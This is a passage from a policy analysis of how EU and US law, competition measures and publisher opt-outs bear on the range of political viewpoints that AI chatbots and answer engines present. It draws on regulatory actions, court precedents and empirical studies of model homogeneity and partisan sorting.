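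The Commission's fines against other companies show what it has prioritised. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over failures in its public archive of advertisements and other breaches. It has also fined Temu €200 million and AliExpress €550 million. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into Grok and X's recommender systems. This is the closest so far to a case about an answer engine, but concerns about child safety prompted it. PPC Land mentions no case about a missing viewpoint.

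Cases are also slow. Temu's fine came almost two years after its designation. At the same pace, a first fine for ChatGPT would come in August 2028. By then, OpenAI would presumably have replaced the models in question several times. Companies can also challenge decisions in court. EUR-Lex's *Case T-120/26* (2026) records that X.AI Holdings, one of the companies the X decision addresses, has asked the EU's General Court to annul that decision on eight grounds.

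The Commission, a political body, enforces the DSA itself. Verfassungsblog's contributors regard this as a weakness at a time when the United States has threatened trade measures over European technology rules and banned some of the officials behind them from entering the country. An investigation into how an American chatbot describes migration policy would probably attract more American pressure than most, which gives the Commission a reason to begin with a less contentious case, such as one about unsafe toys.

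### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act regulates AI as a product and applies to companies too small for the DSA's strictest duties. Three parts of it are relevant to political answers, but none requires diversity of views.

The first is a ban on manipulation, in force since February 2025. It covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It would almost certainly not cover an answer that leaves out one side of the rent control debate. A chatbot secretly built to win votes with invented facts might come closer to being covered, but a regulator would still have to show actual or likely significant harm.

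The second is transparency. Since August 2026, companies have had to make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. ChatGPT's users already know this, and the rule does not require OpenAI to tell them which way its model leans politically. The Act also classes systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour as high-risk, which brings duties on testing, documentation and human oversight. The 2026 amendments postponed those duties to December 2027. They could cover a party's canvassing bot, but probably not a general chatbot that someone asks about a candidate, because they depend on the system's intended purpose.

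The third part concerns general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Next Web reports that developers have had to assess and reduce systemic risks from these models since August 2025, and that enforcement began a year later with questions about their security procedures. The experts advising on these rules highlighted risks such as biological weapons, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Politico that the guidance focuses more on existential risks than on fundamental rights. Of the listed risks, only manipulation has much to do with political answers, and a model can narrow people's views without any intent to manipulate them.

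The two laws therefore leave a gap. Çetin and colleagues describe the DSA as supervising services that carry users' content, and the AI Act as checking the safety of products before release. The rules for an AI search tool depend on how its company packages it, so Copilot inside Bing, Gemini and ChatGPT can face different rules while doing much the same job. Çetin and colleagues propose applying DSA-style checks on information risks to all AI search, wherever it appears. This would be an improvement for viewpoint diversity, because the DSA at least mentions civic discourse, and users who moved from ChatGPT to Claude would keep its protection.

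The AI Act and the DSA overlap when a model is part of a service designated under the DSA. Under a recital in the AI Act, a company that manages the risks under the DSA is presumed to have met the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant risks appear that the DSA does not cover. OpenAI's DSA risk assessment may therefore be the main document a regulator can check for evidence of narrow answers.

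### Media law in the EU and Germany

The European Media Freedom Act, most of which has applied since August 2025, recognises people's right to a plurality of editorially independent media. But the duty to respect that right falls on governments, so a user could not rely on it to demand a fuller answer from ChatGPT.

The Act also bars very large platforms from removing news publishers' content without notice, and sets up a regular dialogue between those platforms and the media on access to diverse sources. Neither rule covers search engines, so ChatGPT fell outside both when the Commission classified it as one. This probably matters little, because publishers usually complain that answer engines use their articles without sending readers to their sites, which the notice rule would not address.

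Germany has the law that most directly concerns diversity of opinion. Its Interstate Media Treaty, an agreement among the federal states that took effect in November 2020, covers "media intermediaries", which select and present other people's journalism. Those with at least a million monthly users in Germany must publish the main criteria by which they select and rank content. Any of these intermediaries with a particularly strong influence on whether people see journalistic content must not discriminate against it, a rule meant to protect diversity of opinion. Discrimination includes departing systematically from the published criteria without good reason.

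This would give German users some of the information that the DSA's Article 27 does not require search engines to provide. Whether the treaty covers chatbots is less certain, because its definition excludes services that combine the journalism into an overall offering of their own. A list of links clearly fits the definition, but an answer that merges five articles into one paragraph may not.

The treaty also protects publishers more than readers. A newspaper that ChatGPT systematically ignored could complain to a media regulator, but a voter whose view on migration never appeared in its answers could not. If nobody had published a good article supporting that view, no publisher could complain either.

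OpenAI's European base in Ireland is another obstacle. EU law generally leaves the regulation of an online service to the country where the company is established. In 2023, after Google and other companies challenged an Austrian law, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a member state cannot impose general obligations on providers based elsewhere in the EU. German regulators who tried to apply the treaty to ChatGPT could expect the same objection.

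## What do American policy and the First Amendment allow?

US federal policy promotes neutrality in chatbots, but no federal law requires them to present diverse views, and an answer can sound neutral while leaving those views out. The government has made neutrality a condition of selling language models to its agencies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has also proposed treating hidden ideological steering as deception. Because the First Amendment bars the government from restricting speech, the government has much more freedom to set conditions on the models it buys than to regulate what chatbots say.

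### Neutrality as a condition of purchase

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. That December the White House budget director issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which explains how agencies must apply the conditions.

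The first condition, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars a model from manipulating its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas" and developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into its output.

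Developers may still include such judgments if the user asks for them or can readily find them. For example, a model would not break the rule by writing the strongest case against rent control if a housing official asked for it. A lean that a model picked up from its training text may not count either, because the rule covers only what developers do "intentionally".

Agencies must ask every vendor for four things: an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a system card, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the two principles. They can ask for more where they need it, for example when the public will use the chatbot. This can include the system prompt, the filters that restrict output, the results and methods of bias tests, and any changes the company made to comply with another government's rules. If OpenAI widened ChatGPT's answers to meet its European duties,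 an American agency could ask it to disclose the change.

If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. But the memorandum sets no test or pass mark for neutrality, so each agency has to judge for itself. A vendor could submit a high score on paired prompts, but its model may still give one-sided answers to plain questions.

The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it. It does not bind national security systems or regulate what companies offer the public, but it could affect ordinary users if a company finds it cheaper to sell everyone the model it adjusted for the government.

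### The FTC's theory of deception

The FTC went further on 1 July 2026 by proposing a policy for chatbots used by the general public. Its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decisions.

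Suppose a company advertises its chatbot as accurate but secretly trains it to favour tenants whenever someone asks about rent control. The FTC's argument, which Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* sets out in detail, would apply as follows:

1. By marketing its chatbot as a tool for solving problems, the company has promised, at least by implication, the best answer the technology allows.
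2. Users therefore reasonably expect the chatbot to aim for accuracy unless the company tells them otherwise.
3. By training the chatbot to help tenants win the argument, the company has given it a different aim.
4. Keeping quiet about that aim is likely to mislead users, so the company has probably broken the law, whatever its reasons.

The reasons could include profit, public pressure or the developer's own politics. The FTC's example is a company that trains a model to correct what the company believes are "historical injustices" in the facts. Ordinary errors, or hallucinations, do not in themselves count as deception, because the company did not design the model to make them. By the same logic, the policy does not seem to cover an unintended lean.

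A company could keep its slant if it told users about it. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a disclosure buried in the terms of service would not be enough, and a single notice might not be either if later marketing contradicts it. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) adds that the notice would have to be more prominent the further the product departs from what users expect.

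PPC Land also points out that the FTC does not define where routine safety training ends and ideological steering begins. How the FTC would treat an instruction to present several positions on every disputed policy is similarly unclear. Most users could reasonably expect that from a balanced chatbot, but a user who asked for a verdict on rent control and got four positions might complain that the company had put its own aim ahead of theirs.

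### Colorado's law and events since July

The proposal carries out an instruction in Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed in December 2025. The order directed the FTC to explain how Section 5 overrides state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models, and gave Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act as an example. That law mainly concerns discrimination in decisions such as hiring, lending and housing. The dispute over it therefore has little direct bearing on political answers, but will help decide whether states can regulate what models produce.

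Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the Colorado law in federal court in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. PPC Land reports that on 27 April the court temporarily barred Colorado's attorney general from enforcing the law. Colorado then replaced it with a narrower act that takes effect in January 2027 and allows penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The FTC says the new act raises many of the same concerns, because it can make AI companies liable for discrimination that results from how customers use their products.

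The FTC (2026) argued that federal law implicitly overrides a state law that conflicts with it. The FTC's own disclosure option weakens this argument. If telling users about a change to a model's output prevents deception, a company can make the change Colorado wants, tell its users, and obey both laws. Arnold & Porter expect states to argue much the same, but add that the FTC could reply that Colorado's law still obstructs federal policy because it pressures developers to make changes that are hard to disclose fully.

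The FTC promised a "final policy" after comments closed on 31 July, but does not appear to have adopted one by early December. In August it announced it would stop pursuing disparate-impact claims, which target policies that look neutral but have unequal effects on different groups. *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice*, by the advocacy group Free Press, presents the two moves as a single campaign against correcting bias in AI.

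On 30 September the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) notes that news reports did not describe the conduct under investigation and that CBS linked the timing to worries about AI safety. The investigation is therefore not evidence that the FTC has begun to enforce its theory about accuracy.

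### The case for action and the objections

Supporters can point out that users have almost no way to detect deliberate steering. They normally can't see a system prompt, and in Sharma and colleagues' experiment people failed to notice when a chatbot was biased in their favour. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), from the think tank FDD, argues that the integrity of AI systems becomes a consumer protection issue as Americans increasingly get their information from them. The policy would also leave companies free to sell a partisan chatbot as long as they were open about it.

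The FTC's evidence of what consumers expect is weak, though. The FTC cites a finding that people accept AI output without further checking over 90% of the time, which PPC Land traces to a *Forbes* column about Anthropic's research. People may leave an answer unchecked because they trust it or because they don't care enough to check, and neither reason shows whether they expect it to be politically neutral.

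Sayyed (2026), in comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, makes this objection in legal terms. The FTC's long-standing policy requires it to find that a company made a representation. If the representation is only implied and its meaning isn't obvious, the agency needs outside evidence that reasonable consumers took that meaning from it. This requirement is probably the most serious practical obstacle to a case, but a good survey of users could meet it.

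The digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue in a joint filing, *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), that the FTC's own examples undermine its premise. The agency quotes xAI promoting Grok as "truth-seeking" and Anthropic describing Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure". These are different promises, and consumers can choose between them.

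The three groups also deny that "accuracy" can describe a model as a whole. A figure for average rents can be right or wrong, but there is no single accurate way to choose which studies an answer mentions or to rank search results. Post-training always involves choices, so developers have no unaltered version to return to. Twenty-one attorneys general, led by the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026), make the same point and add that some deliberate changes, such as stopping a model from helping to build weapons, protect the public without making the model less accurate.

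This objection is stronger against a general standard of accuracy than against the hypothetical case of the tenants. A company that promised balanced answers and secretly instructed its model to take one side would have misled people even if perfect balance is impossible. The digital rights groups accept that the FTC can police false marketing claims. They object to the remedy because the proposal would require a company to redesign its product or carry a disclaimer that satisfies the agency, when normally it would just have to stop making the false claim.

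The groups also think the policy is politically one-sided. The FTC's examples of suppressed accuracy include "so-called 'equity'" and correcting historical injustices, both causes of the left. But the theory applies equally to models that favour the right. If xAI had deliberately trained Grok to match Musk's views on trans rights while marketing it as truth-seeking, the same four steps would lead to the same result. The groups warn that a future commission could also use the policy against models it considered wrong on climate science or vaccines.

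The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation, argues that a chatbot's essay about housing policy is speech, but that software rejecting a tenant's application is conduct, a business decision that states can regulate like any other. It also argues that companies do not deceive consumers by making AI products comply with anti-discrimination law, because consumers expect them to comply. Both arguments are stronger for hiring and housing software than for political answers, which anti-discrimination law usually does not cover.

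The attorneys general argue that only Congress and the courts can decide that federal law overrides a state law. TechFreedom (2026) made a similar point in March, before the FTC published its proposal, noting that Section 5 does not expressly override any state law. The privacy group EPIC and the free-market think tank R Street Institute also commented on the proposal (*Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center*, 2026; *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"*, 2026).

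### What happened when broadcasters had to be balanced

America has already tried a duty to present opposing views. From 1949 to 1987 the fairness doctrine required radio and television stations to cover controversial issues of public importance and to give contrasting views a reasonable hearing. Stations did not have to give each side equal time, and they could spread the views over several programmes.

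The Supreme Court upheld the fairness doctrine in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969). A Pennsylvania radio station had broadcast an attack on the journalist Fred Cook and refused him free time to reply. The Court reasoned that more people wanted to broadcast than there were frequencies, so the government had to choose who got a licence and could require licence holders to share the airwaves with other views.

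By 1985 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which enforced the doctrine, had concluded that it did more harm than good. A station that broadcast one side of a dispute might have to give time to the other, and could avoid this by not covering the dispute at all. The FCC stopped enforcing the doctrine in 1987, and President Reagan vetoed a bill passed by Congress that would have made it law.

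Hazlett and Sosa (1997), in *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?*, examined how radio programming changed after the doctrine ended in 1987. News, talk and public affairs formats grew rapidly, especially on AM radio, as one would expect if the doctrine had discouraged stations from discussing politics. But AM stations were also losing their music audience to FM, and satellites had made national talk shows cheaper to distribute. The study is decent evidence that the doctrine did not increase political discussion, but weaker evidence that it reduced it.

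The study also counted formats, which are a poor measure of viewpoint diversity. Much of the new talk radio was conservative, so a listener could have more political programmes to choose from and still hear only one side. Repeal may have widened the range of opinion on air overall while making it easier for each listener to avoid opposing views.

A similar duty for answer engines could have the same chilling effect. A company that risked a penalty for every incomplete answer about rent control might set its chatbot to decline the question, as some companies have already done with questions about elections. Regulators could discourage this by treating refusals as violations too, but that would force a company to speak on a subject it wanted to avoid.

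### Newspapers, feeds and chatbots

The Supreme Court has refused to let states impose such duties on newspapers. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), it struck down a Florida law requiring newspapers to print free replies from candidates they had criticised. The Court held that editors should choose what to print, and that the cost of printing replies could lead papers to avoid controversy. It ruled this way despite the argument that a few owners had come to control the press. So the small number of leading AI companies would be a poor legal reason to treat chatbots like broadcasters.

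In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court applied this reasoning to social media. Florida and Texas had restricted how large platforms could remove or demote posts, partly because legislators thought the platforms were biased against conservatives. The majority wrote that a platform expresses itself when it chooses and arranges other people's posts. It added, in a passage the digital rights groups quote, that it is not government's job to correct what it sees as bias in the mix of views private speakers offer.

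In *Moody*, the Court left some questions open and sent both cases back to the lower courts for more analysis. As the ACLU notes, the majority also distinguished platforms' own content standards from feeds that respond only to how users behave online. In a separate opinion, Justice Barrett asked whether a company still makes an expressive choice when it leaves the decision to an AI tool.

First Amendment protection for chatbots may depend on how many editorial decisions the company has made. The ACLU cites OpenAI's Model Spec as a set of such decisions, since it tells models which subjects to avoid and what kinds of sources to use. Under this argument, a company with detailed rules on political answers would have a good claim to protection. The claim would be weaker if the chatbot simply repeated each user's opinions, because it would then resemble a feed that responds only to its users'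 behaviour.

Abiri and Towfigh argue that generative AI involves no editorial decision to regulate. If nobody decides what an answer about rents includes, media diversity laws fit badly, but so does the claim that the government is interfering with an editor. AI companies therefore cannot easily use this argument with regulators while claiming in court that their answers are editorial judgments.

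### Has a court ruled that chatbot output is speech?

No appeals court appears to have decided whether a chatbot's answer is speech under the First Amendment. The best-known ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from a federal trial court in Florida. A mother had sued the company behind Character.AI after her teenage son's death. The judge was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech, but she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties later settled, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

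The ACLU cites two other rulings, *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025) in California and *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026) in Hawaii, which protected political content that people had made with AI. In both cases, a person chose to create and publish the message. Neither court decided who, if anyone, is speaking when ChatGPT answers a private question about rent control.

The closest case for answer engines may be *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), which concerned a search engine. A federal court in New York dismissed a claim that the Chinese company had kept pro-democracy writing out of its American search results. The judge treated the ranking as an editorial judgment protected by the First Amendment. If other courts followed this approach, even an answer engine that deliberately left out a political position would have a strong defence.

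Users' rights could protect chatbots even if a court decided that the company was not speaking. The digital rights groups point out that people have their own right to receive information, whatever its source. That right would count against a law that removed a position from answers, but less clearly against a law that added one, since users would then receive more information.

### What companies can be made to disclose

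In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed Ohio to make a lawyer disclose in his advertisements that clients who lost might still have to pay costs. Under that ruling, the government can require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about a service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not too burdensome. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to apply this lenient test to a California rule that made anti-abortion pregnancy centres advertise state services that included abortion.

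An appeals court reached a similar result for social media in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had required platforms to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. The court found that the requirement probably forced companies to state their views on politically contested subjects.

System prompts are the best candidate for compulsory disclosure. They already exist, so a company can publish them without taking a position on anything. The digital rights groups think such a rule might survive a First Amendment challenge, and cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some transparency about system prompts. They are more doubtful about compulsory test scores, because researchers still disagree about what many benchmarks measure. A label such as "leans left" would be even harder to defend. Two sound tests can give very different results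 for the same company's models, so the label would be neither purely factual nor uncontroversial.

The disclaimer the FTC has in mind looks more like the label than the prompt. A company would have to announce that its chatbot puts some other objective ahead of accuracy, and many companies would deny that theirs does. The digital rights groups call this a forced profession of belief. Arnold & Porter expect the FTC to reply that the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial statements. That reply would be strong against a company that had broken a specific promise, but much weaker if the FTC had only inferred the promise from the industry's general marketing.

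### Four measures and their chances in court

The table gives a judgement of how each of four possible measures would fare. Each judgement assumes that courts treat chatbot answers as speech, or at least protect users' right to receive them.

| Measure | Most relevant precedent | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing condition | The government's freedom to choose its own speech | Lawful for the product the agency buys |
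| Disclosure duty | *Zauderer* | Lawful for plain facts, doubtful for labels of political lean |
| Neutrality rule | *Moody* | Probably unlawful |
| Duty to present opposing views | *Tornillo* | Probably unlawful |

Digital rights groups concede that Executive Order 14319's conditions on the models the government buys "may well be permissible". A city housing office that uses a chatbot to answer tenants' questions is speaking for itself and can choose what the chatbot tells them. But the Supreme Court held in a 2013 case about foreign aid that the government cannot use funding to control what an organisation says outside the funded programme. An agency could therefore demand a neutral chatbot for its own website, but probably could not refuse to buy from a company because of the answers its public chatbot gives.

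**Disclosure duty.** A narrow rule requiring companies to publish system prompts has a reasonable chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge. A rule requiring a short notice that other answers to a political question exist, which Shur-Ofry has proposed, might also survive, because the notice would be true and hard to dispute, at least where the question really is open. But the more the notice must reveal about those other answers, the more the rule resembles a duty to present them.

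A neutrality rule, meaning a law against political lean in chatbots, would require officials to read answers and decide which ones were slanted. The majority in *Moody* rejected that kind of rebalancing of private speech. Applying the rule equally to left and right would not solve the problem, because the rule would still forbid a company to build an openly socialist or conservative model. The FTC's proposal is easier to defend because it lets companies keep a slant if they disclose it. But if the agency set the disclosure standard so high that no company could be sure of meeting it, cautious companies would treat the policy as a neutrality rule anyway.

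**Duty to present opposing views.** A state law requiring every chatbot answer about rent control to include four positions would resemble the Florida law on newspapers that the Supreme Court struck down in *Tornillo*. The state could argue that an extra paragraph costs a chatbot almost nothing, whereas a newspaper has limited space. That would probably not be enough, because *Tornillo* also rested on editors' freedom to choose what they publish. The state could also cite *Red Lion*, which upheld a similar duty for broadcasters, but the government does not hand out a limited number of licences to run chatbots, and the Court declined in 1997 to treat the internet like broadcasting.

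The last two measures would have better prospects if a court held that chatbot answers are not the company's speech, and the ruling in *Garcia* shows that a court could. For now, the safest way for an American government to promote viewpoint diversity is to make it a condition of the chatbots it buys. M-26-04 could have required chatbots that answer the public's questions about disputed policies to set out the main positions, with the evidence for each. The constitutional reasoning that supports its neutrality condition would also support this requirement.

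## Would more competition and control for publishers widen the range?

More competition would probably widen the range of answers available, but most people might still use only one chatbot, perhaps one that shares their politics. Giving publishers control over the use of their articles could protect the income that keeps news sites open, but it also lets them withdraw those articles from the answers. Neither measure involves rules on what answers must contain, so both avoid many of the legal problems of a duty to give diverse answers.

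The argument for competition is that a mistake in a single rule can affect every chatbot. If a regulator's list of positions on rent control leaves one out, every compliant chatbot may leave it out too, whereas independent companies would make different mistakes. Suppose each of three chatbots has a 40% chance of omitting a position. All three would omit it only 6.4% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) if their omissions were independent, but 40% of the time if the chatbots were copies of one another.

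Today's models fall between these extremes. In Poole-Dayan and colleagues' benchmark, a single model covered 39% of viewpoints on average, and eight models together covered 69%. If the models' gaps were independent, eight would have covered about 98%, so the models share many gaps. However, some viewpoints may be hard for any short answer to represent in a way that satisfies the people who hold them.

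### How alike are rival models?

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) gave open-ended requests to more than 70 models and used software to score how close their answers were in meaning. The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 71% to 82%.

Those figures overstate how similar the answers are, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request still scored above 0.8, the threshold that the earlier paper used for convergence. The earlier paper's own pairs passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it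 to a river. But changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, so companies could reduce some of the sameness without retraining their models.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked whether switching models changes an answer more than asking the same model again. Across 18 models and 279 requests, the average distance was 0.101 between two answers from one model, 0.176 between answers from different models and 0.895 between unrelated answers. The study combines these into a score:

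(0.895 − 0.176) ÷ (0.895 − 0.101) = 0.905

A score of 1 would mean that switching models makes no more difference than asking again. But the score depends heavily on the comparison with unrelated answers. In Schaeffer and colleagues' study, pairs with different ideas were about 0.29 apart. If the two studies' scales match, replacing 0.895 with 0.29 lowers the score to about 0.6.

Neither study compared models with people. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites an experiment by Wenger and Kenett that did, and that found models' answers to creativity tasks were much more alike than people's. It attributes the sameness to similar designs, training goals and post-training methods. If that is right, a new company that copies its rivals' methods will add little variety.

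Models also look similar in political tests, which are a better guide to their politics than metaphors are, though Grok is a partial exception. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), 7,434 people rated 1,600 answers. For every model except Grok, liberals approved of the default answers more than conservatives did. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six chatbots before Sweden's 2026 election. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral took fairly similar positions. GPT differed mainly by being more neutral, and Grok differed on several questions about migration, crime and gender.

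Grok's political slant has changed considerably. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, a newsletter article by one of Westwood's co-authors, reported that Americans rated Grok the most left-wing of the main models in 2025. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that Grok 4.3 leaned significantly more conservative than Grok 3. The newer version no longer adapted its answers on abortion to liberal users but still did so for conservatives. Brookings found that no other chatbot it tested had shifted much in response to the change of politics in Washington. The range of views may therefore depend more on one owner's decision to be different than on the number of companies, which would make that range fragile.

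A rival can also add a different source. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared biographies of 1,614 American politicians in Wikipedia and in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI's model writes. Grokipedia's version read as if a more conservative author than Wikipedia's had written it for nine in ten Republicans, but for only about half of Democrats. An answer engine that cites both encyclopedias has a wider range of accounts to draw on, but the study did not test which account was more accurate.

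### Do people choose chatbots that match their politics?

Republicans and Democrats choose different AI systems to some extent, at least in experiments. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,884 Americans compared four AI systems and then picked one. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties' choices was 10 percentage points in the first task and 20 points in a later one that paid people for accurate answers, so their choices still overlapped a lot.

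People also tended to stick with their choice. In the experiment, 71% returned to a model they had preferred before, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The study's figures imply that about 77% returned when they saw the brand names and 65% when they did not, so habit or quality probably explains more of this than branding does.

Openly partisan chatbots might produce stronger sorting, because their politics are easy to recognise. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), most participants correctly perceived whether a fact-checking chatbot leaned left or right. But few of the main chatbots are openly partisan, and people also choose a chatbot for its price or quality, or because their phone came with one. Burn-Murdoch's analysis adjusted for partisan differences in which chatbots people use, so some sorting seems to happen outside experiments too, though the experiments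 can't show how much.

People who choose a chatbot by brand may not get answers they agree with either, as the left-leaning answers from Gab's Arya show. Free Systems also doubts that Americans of any party want an AI that keeps them in an echo chamber.

Sorting could become more serious if companies train their models on feedback from their own users. Törnberg and colleagues tested this by training two copies of the same model, one on simulated feedback from a 90% Democratic audience and the other on simulated feedback from a 90% Republican audience. They asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties disagree. The copies chose different answers 12% of the time for a Mistral model, 21% for one of OpenAI's open models and 41% for a Qwen model. In every run, the differences on average followed the politics of the feedback.

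The experiment shows only that the effect is possible. Its audiences were far more partisan than the choices in the first experiment suggest, and gentler training reduced the disagreement to between 3% and 4% in the two models tested. In a simulation with 5,000 users and four models, small initial differences grew only when users cared enough about politics and models responded strongly enough to feedback.

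Companies could prevent most of this by pooling feedback from different audiences. In a test with a small model, full pooling cut the share of questions on which the copies disagreed from 31.9% to 3.8%. But if rival companies pooled their feedback, their models would lose some of the independence that makes competition useful. A reasonable compromise would be for each company to balance feedback from its own users and make its own decisions about everything else.

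### Making room for rivals

Regulators in Britain and the EU are already trying to weaken Google's hold on search. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in October 2025, which allows the CMA to write rules for Google alone. In September 2026 it proposed a screen on which people would choose their search service. *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants* (Rijo, 2026) reports that users of Chrome on computers and iPhones could not skip the screen, and would try their chosen service for at least a week. *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the CMA was still considering responses to the proposal on 5 November.

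In July 2026 the EU ordered Google to share search data and open its Android system to rival AI services (Euronews, *EU orders Google to open Android to rival AI services*, 2026). Rival search engines and chatbots will get daily search records at prices based on cost. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* that Google failed to have most one-off searches removed from the data. Those searches could especially help rivals answer questions about obscure local policies, where a chatbot's lean may have the most influence.

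These measures make it easier to start a rival service and find users for it, but they don't make its answers different. A new answer engine that uses an OpenAI model and searches the same few newspapers as its rivals would give much the same account of a topic such as rent control.

### When news sites lose readers

Answer engines that search the web rely on publishers for the pages they summarise. *From Crisis to Renewal* (2026), a policy brief by researchers at the think tanks interface and IPPR, argues that AI summaries threaten the supply of these pages. Readers who stay on Google don't see a news site's advertisements, so the site earns less and may eventually close. Small sites that depend on advertising would be the most exposed, while subscription papers and public broadcasters would last longer.

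The evidence for the first step, the loss of clicks, is fairly good, but the later steps are mostly forecasts. Publishers expect traffic from search engines to fall by 43% within three years, though they also want compensation, which gives them a reason to predict large losses. The brief does not show that summaries have already reduced the number of news outlets.

Interface and IPPR want regulators to use competition law first, because it can change Google's behaviour soonest. They find the EU's Digital Markets Act too rigid, since it applies a fixed list of duties to the largest platforms. Events since their brief appeared in April support that criticism. In July the European Commission fined Google €460 million under the act for favouring its own services, such as flight and hotel search. *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026) notes that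 the decision does not cover AI Overviews. For those, the Commission must use its older and slower powers against companies that abuse a dominant position.

| | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Legal tool | Rules written for Google | General ban on abuse of dominance |
| Progress | First rule within eight months of Google's designation | Inquiry opened in December 2025 and still open in late October 2026 |
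| Opt-out from AI summaries | Required, with nine months to comply | Offered by Google and under review |
| Payment to publishers | Not required so far | One of the issues in the inquiry |

The British rule, the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), dates from 3 June 2026. It obliges Google to let publishers withhold their pages from AI features and from AI training, and forbids it to punish them for this by ranking them lower in ordinary search results. Google must also credit sources clearly and give publishers figures on how people use their content in AI answers. It has until March 2027 to make all the changes.

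Newstex's *What the CMA's new Google rules mean for content licensing* reports that magazine publishers object to having a single control for AI Overviews, AI Mode and similar features, because a magazine can't appear in one and stay out of another. Opting out also doesn't undo past training. PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt out rights today* reports that Google considers it infeasible to remove material its models have already absorbed.

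The EU inquiry may depend on whether publishers consider a similar opt-out good enough. Regulators sent publishers a questionnaire asking whether they would use it (Reuters, 2026, *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out*). On 29 October, five French publishing groups announced a complaint to support the inquiry. They say publishers still lack effective control, but their statement contains no traffic figures (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). The Commission could fine Google up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

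### The dilemma of opting out

A newspaper that opts out keeps its articles out of Google's summaries, but Google can still write a summary from other newspapers' articles. A hypothetical example with ten similar newspapers shows why few may want to be the first to opt out. It uses Pew's click rates, which may exaggerate the effect of summaries. Without a summary, 1,000 searches produce 150 clicks on ordinary links. With a summary, they produce 80 clicks on ordinary links and 10 on the sources cited in the summary. The ten newspapers share the clicks on ordinary links equally, and those cited in the summary share the other 10 equally.

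| Clicks for one newspaper | The other nine stay in | The other nine opt out |
|---|---|---|
| It stays in | 9 | 18 |
| It opts out | 8 | 15 |

Each newspaper gets more clicks by staying in, whatever the others do. But each gets only 9 clicks if all ten stay in, compared with 15 if all ten opt out. An individual right to opt out therefore gives little bargaining power to a newspaper with many substitutes. A newspaper with unique reporting has more, because Google can't easily replace it.

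Opting out could also make chatbots' answers worse. Campaigners who fund websites to spread a message have every reason to let chatbots use them. These websites include the partisan sites posing as local news that chatbots cited before the midterms. If independent local papers opted out, such sites could supply more of what chatbots write about local candidates.

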